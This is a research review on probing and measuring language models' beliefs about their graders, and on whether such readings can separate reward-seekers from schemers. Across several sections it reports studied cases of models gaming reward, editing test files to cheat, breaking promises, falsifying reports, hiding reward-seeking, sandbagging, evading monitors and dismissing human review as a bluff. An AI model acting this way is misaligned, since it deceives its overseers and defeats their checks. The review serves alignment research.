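All three habits became less common. The model also earned less behavioural reward, the part of its score that depends on how it behaves, and the drop was largest with the most specific of the three directions. The researchers did not measure other effects, but they report that the steering mainly changed how the solutions were presented, not their content or implementation.

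This is the best evidence in the card that a representation of the grader influences what the model does. The drop in reward adds little, because if the grader rewards these habits, the score has to fall when they become less common. The most specific direction is the hardest to interpret, because its prompt mentions a style that exploits a judge and the direction may partly encode the style itself. Subtracting it could then remove the habits without changing any belief about a grader. The direction from the prompt that mentions only training and grading partly avoids this problem.

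Even that direction may contain more than the researchers intended. Anthropic notes that Aranguri and Bloom found this problem with a direction for evaluation awareness that was built in a similar way from one pair of prompts. Steering with that direction may also make a model more conversational and friendly. The three habits are matters of style, so a similar side effect could be mistaken for an effect of grader awareness.

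The test also has no target for its result, unlike Ehrlich and colleagues' belief patching, because nobody can calculate how many fewer judgement calls Claude should mention if its belief in a grader falls by a given amount. It can therefore show the direction of an effect but not whether its size is right.

The researchers worried that grader awareness might lead the model to behave well in training but not in real use, where it does not expect a grader. The steering results provide some evidence for this, but only for superficial habits that the researchers think are not obviously desirable anyway. They also worried that the model might acquire a general tendency to exploit any criterion for success, but they have no direct evidence for or against this. They note that a controlled experiment would steer the model towards grader awareness and look for more exploitative behaviour, but the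 card does not include one.

Steering against grader awareness did not cause an egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. Anthropic saw a larger effect when it inhibited evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model became moderately more willing to do harmful things in tests, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The two results are not directly comparable, because the grader experiments used coding environments that offered few opportunities for that kind of harm.

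### Realistic prompts

If the model's habits depend on a belief that a grader is present, they should become less common when the prompt looks less like training. The researchers first checked internal coding sessions, where people use the model for real work, and found little grader awareness. The awareness therefore seems to depend on features specific to the training environments. But real sessions differ from training in many ways, so the researchers could not tell from this comparison which features matter.

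For a more controlled test, the researchers edited prompts from the training environments, rewriting the user's message to sound more natural and replacing some of the surrounding software with parts of the system that real users work with. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, much as under steering, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly.

The measure may be too coarse to capture the whole change. A description either mentions a grader or does not, so a belief that weakened without disappearing might still count as awareness. Anthropic's researchers draw the simpler conclusion that other features of the prompts also influence these habits. For example, the model may have learned to write in a particular way when a request has a particular format. Training could create that link without any belief about the grader.

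The researchers are not concerned about the model's alignment based on these results, but they recommend monitoring grader awareness because too much of it could change how a model behaves in real use. In the experiment with edited prompts, however, the model's behaviour changed substantially while measured awareness changed little, so monitoring awareness alone would have missed most of the difference.

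## Models taught known beliefs about what graders reward

Nobody knows what Claude believes about its graders, so Anthropic had no correct value to compare its readings of Claude with. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model the belief themselves. If they teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards honesty and another copy the opposite, a probe for reward beliefs should detect the belief each copy learned.

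### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The main way to teach a belief is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Researchers continue a language model's training on invented documents that take some claim for granted, until the model treats the claim as true. In a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this in four steps:

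1. They wrote several paragraphs about a fictional world in which the claim is true, with background and supporting reasons.
2. A language model broke this description into separate facts.
3. The same model expanded the facts into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers.
4. They trained the target model to predict the documents token by token, as in ordinary pretraining.

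One of the documents is a script for a programming video. It claims that graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that solutions using them pass 96% of code-quality checks.

The model could predict the documents well by learning only that a certain kind of text contains the claim, without applying the claim anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether the model used the claim in related problems, held on to it when challenged, and represented it in its activations like a true fact. SDF often produced beliefs that passed these tests, while prompting and direct edits to the model's internals did not. Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from true facts. According to an appendix, documents work better when they state the claim directly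 and agree with the fictional world, and realism matters much less.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries an intermediate method, which trains a model on such documents with the relevant facts listed in its prompt. This produced stronger beliefs than ordinary prompting, but the model gave them up more easily than SDF beliefs when a user kept disputing them.

SDF does not fully solve the problem of having no correct answer to check against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that, to check whether the fine-tuning worked, researchers have to use essentially the same methods they would use to find out whether any other model holds a belief. They know what they taught the model, but not how firmly it believes it or in which situations.

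A taught belief about graders also differs from the recurrent agents' task beliefs because it is stored in the weights rather than formed during an episode. To act on it, the model still has to recall it and infer that it applies to the grader scoring the current task.

### A model that had read about 52 biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early use of the technique. Reward models learn to imitate human judgements and then score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have these biases. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later worked with a variant of the model, the documents centre on a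 fictional University of Oxford paper, and some of the biases are harmful, such as one against advising people to see a doctor.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. When tested, it also exploited the five they had held back, which it had only read about. It had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

The five held-back biases matter because chocolate in recipes has nothing in common with, say, a particular coding habit, except that the model was trained on text describing both as favoured by reward models. If training had only taught the model 47 separate habits, it would have no reason to show the other five. The model might not be pursuing a high score, since it could have learned to copy whatever reward-model biases the text described. In both cases, its belief about what reward models favour determines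 its behaviour, as a test of a reward-belief probe requires.

By default, the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. The researchers trained it to conceal this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### The blind audit

The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing how it had acquired its habits. After a period of open exploration, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams, all with access to the training data, traced the behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the biases. They found the small part of the data that describes those biases. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may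 not contain such a convenient explanation.

The best-performing team made its breakthrough with sparse autoencoders, after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, searched through the features, and found one that was also active on the documents about reward models. An ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well with the same sentence. The result may therefore only reflect that the sentence and the documents both discuss AI misbehaviour, rather than show a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding, as it at first seemed to.

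A chocolate omelette recipe written by the model gave clearer evidence. A search for similar text turns up only other recipes, but features for reward-model bias were active alongside cooking features while the model wrote it. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

Of the language-model cases, this one comes closest to a complete test of a reward belief. The researchers taught the model the belief, found features linked to it in the activations during an unrelated task, and changed the model's behaviour by changing those features. But they had no copy of the model with the opposite belief, so they could not check whether the features encode what reward models favour or just the topic of reward models.

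Success also depended on the sparse autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which AI agents repeated the audit. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when its training data left out the invented documents. This seriously limits the method's use for monitoring, because a belief that a model picks up through reinforcement learning may not be written in any document.

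### Auditing without the training data

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA. They trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic data that did not include the invented documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original audit. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the target model knew its own habits were documented errors of reward models.

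Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA on the reply. Some descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. These descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything.

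A 13% success rate is still low. If each audit independently had that chance of success, twelve audits would produce at least one correct report about 81% of the time. But auditors who did not already know the answer would have to distinguish correct reports from incorrect ones.

The grading may also have favoured the NLA somewhat. The researchers judged that the earlier grading instructions gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, and added a clause to correct this. They then adjusted the instructions until the automatic grader agreed with their verdicts on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it rewards the kind of evidence an NLA is designed to produce.

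The NLA offered no advantage to agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents. These agents often searched for a phrase like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they wrongly expected to find the cause there. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to a belief about what earns a high score.

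### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Marks and colleagues built a model that acts on its beliefs about reward, but nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model does the same. Højmark and colleagues set out to measure this. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences causally affect its behaviour.

Describing the grader in a prompt can give misleading results. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test, and submitted the code the user wanted. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could be seeking the approval of a different grader, the one behind the test. The researchers therefore used SDF to teach the belief.

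Teaching the model only about the grader was not enough to show why its behaviour changed. A model that learns its grader prefers list comprehensions may write more of them to please the grader, or because it has concluded that users like them too. The researchers call the second explanation belief transfer, and they saw it in preliminary experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law, and changed its code accordingly.

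They solved this by putting the grader in conflict with someone else. In one copy of the model, the documents describe a grader that rewards a feature and another party that wants the opposite. In the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's work and a share $p_2$ of the second's, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

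A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. Using log-odds avoids understating changes in features that are already very common or very rare.

Suppose that the influences on the model add up in log-odds. Let $b$ be the model's existing tendency to use the feature, including any general effect of reading the documents, $g$ the influence of the grader's preference, and $d$ the influence of the other party's. The first copy then has log-odds of $b+g-d$ and the second $b-g+d$, so the gap is $2(g-d)$. The existing tendency cancels out, which is the main advantage of the design. But a gap of zero can mean that neither party influences the model or that both influence it equally. The gap therefore measures the grader's influence only relative to the other party's, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that some authority they did not test could have more influence than either.

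### The o3 checkpoints

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run in the lineage of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. This run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers began with three features of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The four parties were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that the researchers expected to carry little weight. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of parties and two directions.

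Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. For pairs without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves a promise. On two of the other main sets of tasks, it was smaller and uncertain for some pairs, and the researchers do not know why.

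They then turned to a choice with moral weight. In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences are swapped. With about 300 attempts per condition, the copies broke the promise at these rates:

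| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports for a regulator.

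Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Fine-tuning it on documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already expected graders to reward completion. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the copies removes shared effects of this kind.

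The two o3 checkpoints differed little when the researchers put hints about a grader in the prompt. They mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning and took actions aimed at it in 39–42% of cases. The tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that testing with prompts alone could have missed the change.

The honesty result is less secure than the coding-style result for two reasons. First, the promise task resembles the situations in the documents, which also involve an obstacle that a model can get past by secretly breaking a rule, so the model did not have to generalise far. Second, the honesty experiment tested only one pair, the grader against OpenAI's leadership. Without a pair that leaves out the grader, the experiment cannot show that the late checkpoint had become more sensitive to graders specifically.

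### Checks on models with known dispositions

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when the users wanted the opposite.

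On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader against the users, contrary to its training. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and their own tests showed that this version had learned its role least well. Training had at least moved the gap towards the users. This explanation is plausible, but the validation is somewhat weaker if a wrong answer can be attributed to the model being tested.

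Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a more independent check. It had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding problems, and both had learned to cheat by modifying the files that tested their work. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. For list comprehensions, they measured the following average gaps in the grader's favour:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
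|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had also gotten the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit test files. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret, because the documents describe OpenAI's graders and leaders, which may have little relevance to another company's model.

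### Doubts about the fine-tuning

The conclusions concern the original checkpoints, but the measurements come from fine-tuned copies. Højmark and colleagues have to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. They were careful to describe what the parties prefer and never how AI models respond. This precaution matters because Hu, Wright and colleagues found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that documents merely discussing Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its rewards made a model do so more or less often, depending on the documents.

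In early experiments, models could answer questions about the new facts but often failed to use them while working. To make the facts more prominent, the researchers left out two features of the standard method, a tag at the start of each document and a share of ordinary text in the training mix. Even then, models rarely recalled the facts in some environments. If the method finds no effect in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the fine-tuning may not have worked well enough.

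Differences between the sets of documents, such as how believable they are, could also favour one party, but they cannot easily explain a change between checkpoints that read the same documents. The pairs without a grader show that later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents. These pairs are weaker evidence against the narrower possibility that reinforcement learning had made the model better at absorbing and recalling facts about graders in particular. The researchers tested several alternative explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found none that accounts for the trend.

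The results may also not generalize, because the rising trend comes from a single training run and most of the tasks are short. More capable models might notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

### Testing a probe on the paired copies

Højmark and colleagues changed what the models had read and measured how they behaved, without examining any activations. In a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's results on grader awareness consistent with their own trend, but stress that those results do not measure reward-seeking directly. The two lines of work complement each other, since Anthropic looked for the belief without knowing the right answer, while the contrastive study controlled what the belief was.

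The paired copies could bring them together. Researchers could fit a probe on the original model, run it on both copies during the same task, and check whether its reading reverses. A reversal would not be enough, however, because in each pair the other party always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. A probe that read the leadership's wishes with the sign reversed would look just as good. Two more copies, in which both parties agree, would expose the mistake:

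| Copy | Grader rewards | Leadership wants | Correct reading | Reading the leadership's wishes in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completion | Honesty | Completion | Completion |
| 2 | Honesty | Completion | Honesty | Honesty |
| 3 | Completion | Completion | Completion | Honesty |
| 4 | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty | Completion |

Another risk is that the probe detects traces of the fine-tuning itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds such traces in models trained on invented documents, and reports that mixing in unrelated text weakens them. Højmark and colleagues left out unrelated text to make the facts more prominent, so their copies may carry unusually strong traces. Both copies in a pair were trained on text about the same parties and features, so traces of the topic should cancel out. Traces of a repeated phrase such as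 "the grader rewards honesty" would still differ between the copies, whether or not the model used the phrase.

To help settle that, researchers could take the estimated grader belief from the late checkpoint's first copy, insert it into the second copy during the promise task, and see whether the rate of broken promises rises from 9% towards 87%. The gap between those rates is only an approximate target for the size of the effect, because the copies may also differ in other ways.

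A working probe could help explain why the early checkpoint showed only a small difference, 40% against 24%. That checkpoint may have represented what the grader rewards but been less influenced by it than the late checkpoint, or it may have failed to recall the fact while working. Equally strong beliefs in both checkpoints would support the first explanation, and a weaker reading in the early one would support the second. The researchers measured promise-breaking repeatedly during fine-tuning, so a probe at the same points could also show whether the belief appears before the behaviour changes.

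As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a reward-belief probe on such pairs. The closest results are from audits of the model trained on text about 52 biases, but those audits had no copy with the opposite belief for comparison. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to examine whether an implanted fact changes related beliefs, but its facts are about topics such as a newly discovered planet, not graders. The o3 checkpoints are not public, but other researchers could build the pairs themselves using the documents Apollo has released and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download.

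Even if the probe works on these copies, it may not work on beliefs that a model forms through reinforcement learning. A model that has read thousands of documents about its grader may represent the grader's preferences in words and recall them explicitly. A model that has learned from millions of scored attempts may represent the same preferences differently, or may have habits that score well without having any belief about the grader.

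## Whether a reading of reward beliefs can reveal scheming

Nobody can yet read a language model's reward belief accurately at every step. If developers could, they would know which behavior the model expects to score well. That would not be enough to tell whether the model is scheming, because they would also need to know why it behaves well. The reading would still have other uses, and those are the best reason to build such a monitor.

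### What a reading could catch

A user might ask for a program that can process any invoice, in a training environment whose grader runs five tests that the model can see. If a probe indicates that the model is 90% confident that only those five tests count, the developers learn that it has inferred a different task from the one in the prompt. They learn this before the model writes any code, regardless of its motives. Either the grader has a loophole or the model has misunderstood the grader, and either problem is worth fixing.

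Models do act on gaps of this kind. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests of checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on a problem like the odd-or-even one given to Claude, in which a hint about reward contradicts the instructions. A late checkpoint from the capabilities-focused training followed the hint more often than an early one. It did so when the hint mentioned a reward, a score or a grade, but not when it mentioned a cost or a loss, so the model was responding to the hint's meaning. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint after the researchers told it that this was misaligned and unwanted, or that a human would review its reasoning. In these tests the model wrote about the reward at length, so a reader needed no probe, but if a model reached the same conclusion without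 writing it down, only its activations could show it.

A reading might also give early warning of a bad training environment. Højmark and colleagues hypothesise that a sudden rise in a model's sensitivity to its grader could mean that the grader has begun to reward something the model perceives as unintended. They have not validated this, and their method requires fine-tuning copies of every checkpoint, whereas a probe could run on the original model during training. Anthropic found that unspoken grader awareness was concentrated in environments with exploitable graders, which suggests that the signal exists. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of its activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up.

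### When the written reasoning is silent

Developers now rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. But a model can stop mentioning something there that it still recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness of being tested had declined.

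*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams, ICML 2026 workshop) examined the problem under controlled conditions using model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular trait so that researchers can study it. These models use Python type hints, optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles, more often when the context resembles an evaluation than when it resembles ordinary use. The type hints are harmless, but they show that the model is treating the two contexts differently. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* describes one such organism, a version of Llama 3.3 Nemotron that learned the habit from invented documents.

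Montoya and colleagues had their models regenerate parts of their reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The habit survived, with a gap in type-hint use between the two contexts of 7.0% in the main Nemotron organism and 65.3% in a smaller one based on Qwen3.5. The researchers then applied linear probes trained only on contrasts unrelated to coding. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the Nemotron model's responses and 0.71 on the Qwen3.5 model's. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The habit came from training designed to produce it, so the study shows that silent awareness can affect behaviour but not how often it does in ordinary models.

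The need for such methods grew in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. It also says that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations.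 OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. If more of the reasoning takes place in the activations, reading them becomes more important, but not necessarily easier.

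### Probes on single prompts

Activation methods did poorly in a stricter test by Donnelly and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents so that it would add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The presence or absence of § therefore showed, at least approximately, whether the model had recognised the prompt as a test.

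The researchers tried ten linear probes and two newer tools, the Jacobian Lens and an Activation Oracle. The lens translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The oracle is a copy of the model that answers questions about an activation. The researchers built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none of them could have learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC for the best version of each method was 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the lens and 0.63 for the oracle. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance.

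Montoya and colleagues used probes to try to distinguish evaluation-like contexts from deployment-like ones. Donnelly and colleagues tried to identify which prompts within a single dataset the model had recognised, which is harder because prompts in one dataset tend to look alike. A monitor for individual episodes has to solve this harder problem.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original Qwen model had voiced suspicions about the purpose of 14% of the HarmBench prompts. Because the symbol mostly follows exam formats, a probe that correctly detected suspicion of a safety test would have scored badly against it.

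Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also found that a probe could separate groups of prompts but reveal little about how a model would respond to a single prompt. In each of six open-weight models, a linear probe at the best layer distinguished benchmark prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. At least 93.9% of each model's responses did not mention a test, which left little variation to predict. The weak correlation could therefore mean that the probe misjudged single prompts or that the models recognised tests without mentioning them.

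All these studies concern the belief that a test is under way. A belief about what the grader rewards could take more forms, so it would probably be at least as hard to read from one episode.

### Three agents with the same belief

Suppose the reading is perfect and three agents attempt the invoice task. The intent-aligned agent wants the program to work because the user does. The reward-seeker wants a high score. The schemer wants to pursue a different goal after deployment, and it wants a high score now so that its developers do not modify it. All three have seen the same evidence about the grader, and each assigns probability 0.9 to the rule that only the visible tests count.

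The probe returns 0.9 for all three. If the reading is equally likely under every motive, it cannot change the probabilities of the motives, just as a payout on the right-hand lever could not change the probabilities of the two reward rules. Developers who started with 90% for the intent-aligned agent, 9% for the reward-seeker and 1% for the schemer would finish with the same numbers.

In real models the likelihoods may differ. A reward-seeker uses its belief about the grader all the time, so training might give it a stronger or more detailed representation of the grader than an intent-aligned agent needs. Suppose a reading of 0.9 were three times as likely in reward-seekers and schemers as in intent-aligned agents. The probabilities would become 75% for the intent-aligned agent, 22.5% for the reward-seeker and 2.5% for the schemer. The reading is some evidence against the intent-aligned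 agent, but the reward-seeker is still nine times as likely as the schemer, as before.

Changing the belief reveals more than reading it. Suppose researchers lower the belief in the visible-tests rule from 0.9 to 0.1, so that each agent now expects to be graded on invoices it has not seen. The intent-aligned agent writes a working program before and after the change. The reward-seeker and the schemer might have hard-coded the five expected answers before, but now they also write a working program. Højmark and colleagues used the same logic in their contrastive study, but they changed beliefs through training documents instead of editing activations.

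The edit does not distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal if the model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, and instrumental if the model seeks approval to protect another objective. Their definition of reward-seeking explicitly covers both. An episode they cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is ambiguous in the same way. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. A reward-seeker might do this to protect its score, and a schemer might do it to avoid retraining.

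*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the same good behaviour can have different motives. It trained a model whose behaviour depended on whether it believed someone was supervising it. A language model then labelled the apparent motive in each episode where the trained model complied with a company policy. The model complied in some episodes just to follow the policy, and in others to avoid being shut down, either for its own sake or so that it could keep helping users. Reinforcement learning rewarded compliance whatever the motive, and tended to amplify whichever motive was most common at the start. Only the policy-following motive led the model to comply whether or not anyone was monitoring. The motive labels are less certain than the behaviour because they depend on the judge's interpretation of the episodes.

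### What else would have to be read

A schemer differs from a reward-seeker in what it expects a good score to lead to. The relevant beliefs include whether the model is in training or deployment, whether its score will affect how developers modify or use it, and what it could do with any influence it gains. The three agents should respond differently to changes in these beliefs:

| Belief after the edit | Intent-aligned agent | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
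|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards something else | Does the intended task | Follows the new rule | Follows the new rule |
| The score counts as reward but will not affect later training or deployment | Does the intended task | Still follows the grader | No longer has a reason to follow the grader |
| No grader is present, and nothing the agent does will affect its future | Does the intended task | Hard to predict | Pursues its own goal if it can |

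The second edit is the important one for distinguishing a reward-seeker from a schemer, but it is easy to get wrong. If it made the model doubt that the score counted as reward, it would stop the reward-seeker too, and the result would look like scheming.

Reading these additional beliefs would not be enough to identify a schemer. Developers do modify models that perform badly, and an intent-aligned agent may know this as well as a schemer does. The same problem applies to every belief about the outside world, because an accurate agent will hold that belief whatever its goals are. Evidence about motive comes from whether the agent's behaviour depends on the belief.

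*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, another ICML 2026 study, takes a step towards measuring that dependence. It splits the usual direction for evaluation awareness in two, using one probe for recognising the situation and one for selecting an action. Steering along one of the recognition directions made a model organism behave more as it does in tests, but did not proportionally increase how often it mentioned tests. A monitor for scheming would similarly need to separate whether a model represents what the grader rewards from whether it chooses an action for that reason.

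Reading the goal directly would be the most informative option. But a goal is harder to define as a probe target than a probability, and researchers would again need models with known goals to check the reading.

### Reward-seekers, fitness-seekers and schemers

The three agents are simplified cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classifies motives by their place in a causal chain. An action earns a reward, training reinforces the pattern of thought that produced the action, and that pattern then influences what the deployed model does. A fitness-seeker wants this influence or something shortly before it in the chain, while a schemer wants a consequence of having the influence. A model may instead have a "kludge", a collection of narrower drives that together score well in training.

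| Motive | What the AI wants |
|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward in the current training episode |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | A high sum of the rewards that follow the current action |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the one doing the work in deployment, even at the cost of reward |
| Schemer | Something further off that influence in deployment would make possible |

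The return on an action at step $t$ is $G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$, where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, and a return-seeker behaves like a reward-seeker. Even a complete reading of their beliefs about the grader would show no difference between them.

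Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers plausible because their goals are simple and apply in every training environment. A schemer has such a goal too, but it also has to work out that a good score serves its long-term plans. If that reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

The proposed way to tell some of these motives apart is an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control over its weights and training process in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the offer, even if it expects developers to retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline to avoid notice. But the AI may not believe the offer, in which case its refusal is uninformative. A belief probe might show whether the AI believed the offer.

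Redwood Research also distinguishes fitness-seekers that condition on being in training from those that do not. A conditioning fitness-seeker acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against it. A non-conditioning one gives its other motives more weight as it becomes more confident that it is in deployment. If a monitor read the same 0.05 probability of being in training from both agents, the reading would predict a change in behaviour only for the non-conditioning one, because the two agents act differently on the same belief.

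A model's motives are probably mixed. Redwood Research argues that a fitness-seeker with even a small long-term desire for power could try to undermine its developers when doing so would barely reduce its reward. A monitor that classified such a model as a reward-seeker would be mostly right but would miss this risk.

### The dispute over o3's motives

The late o3 checkpoint is hard to classify even though it writes a great deal about reward. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied it thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is". That researcher disagrees with a common reaction to the checkpoint's reasoning, which was that it was "just" a reward-on-the-episode seeker and therefore less worrying.

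The opposing view in that discussion is that the environment is something like an honest test. A schemer or an influence-seeker should not follow such an obvious hint against instructions, because doing so would reveal its misalignment for almost no gain. On this view, following the hint is evidence of reward-seeking.

The researcher gives several reasons for doubt. The model did not reason like an agent that accepts exposure in return for reward. It often argued that nobody would catch it, or that the developers really wanted it to follow the hint. When told that humans would review its reasoning, it suggested this was a bluff. Misbehaviour in a toy problem also rarely leads to expensive retraining, so a model with a hidden goal could correctly judge the risk to be small. And if seeking reward works almost everywhere in training, such a model could learn to do it without thinking about its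 long-term goal each time.

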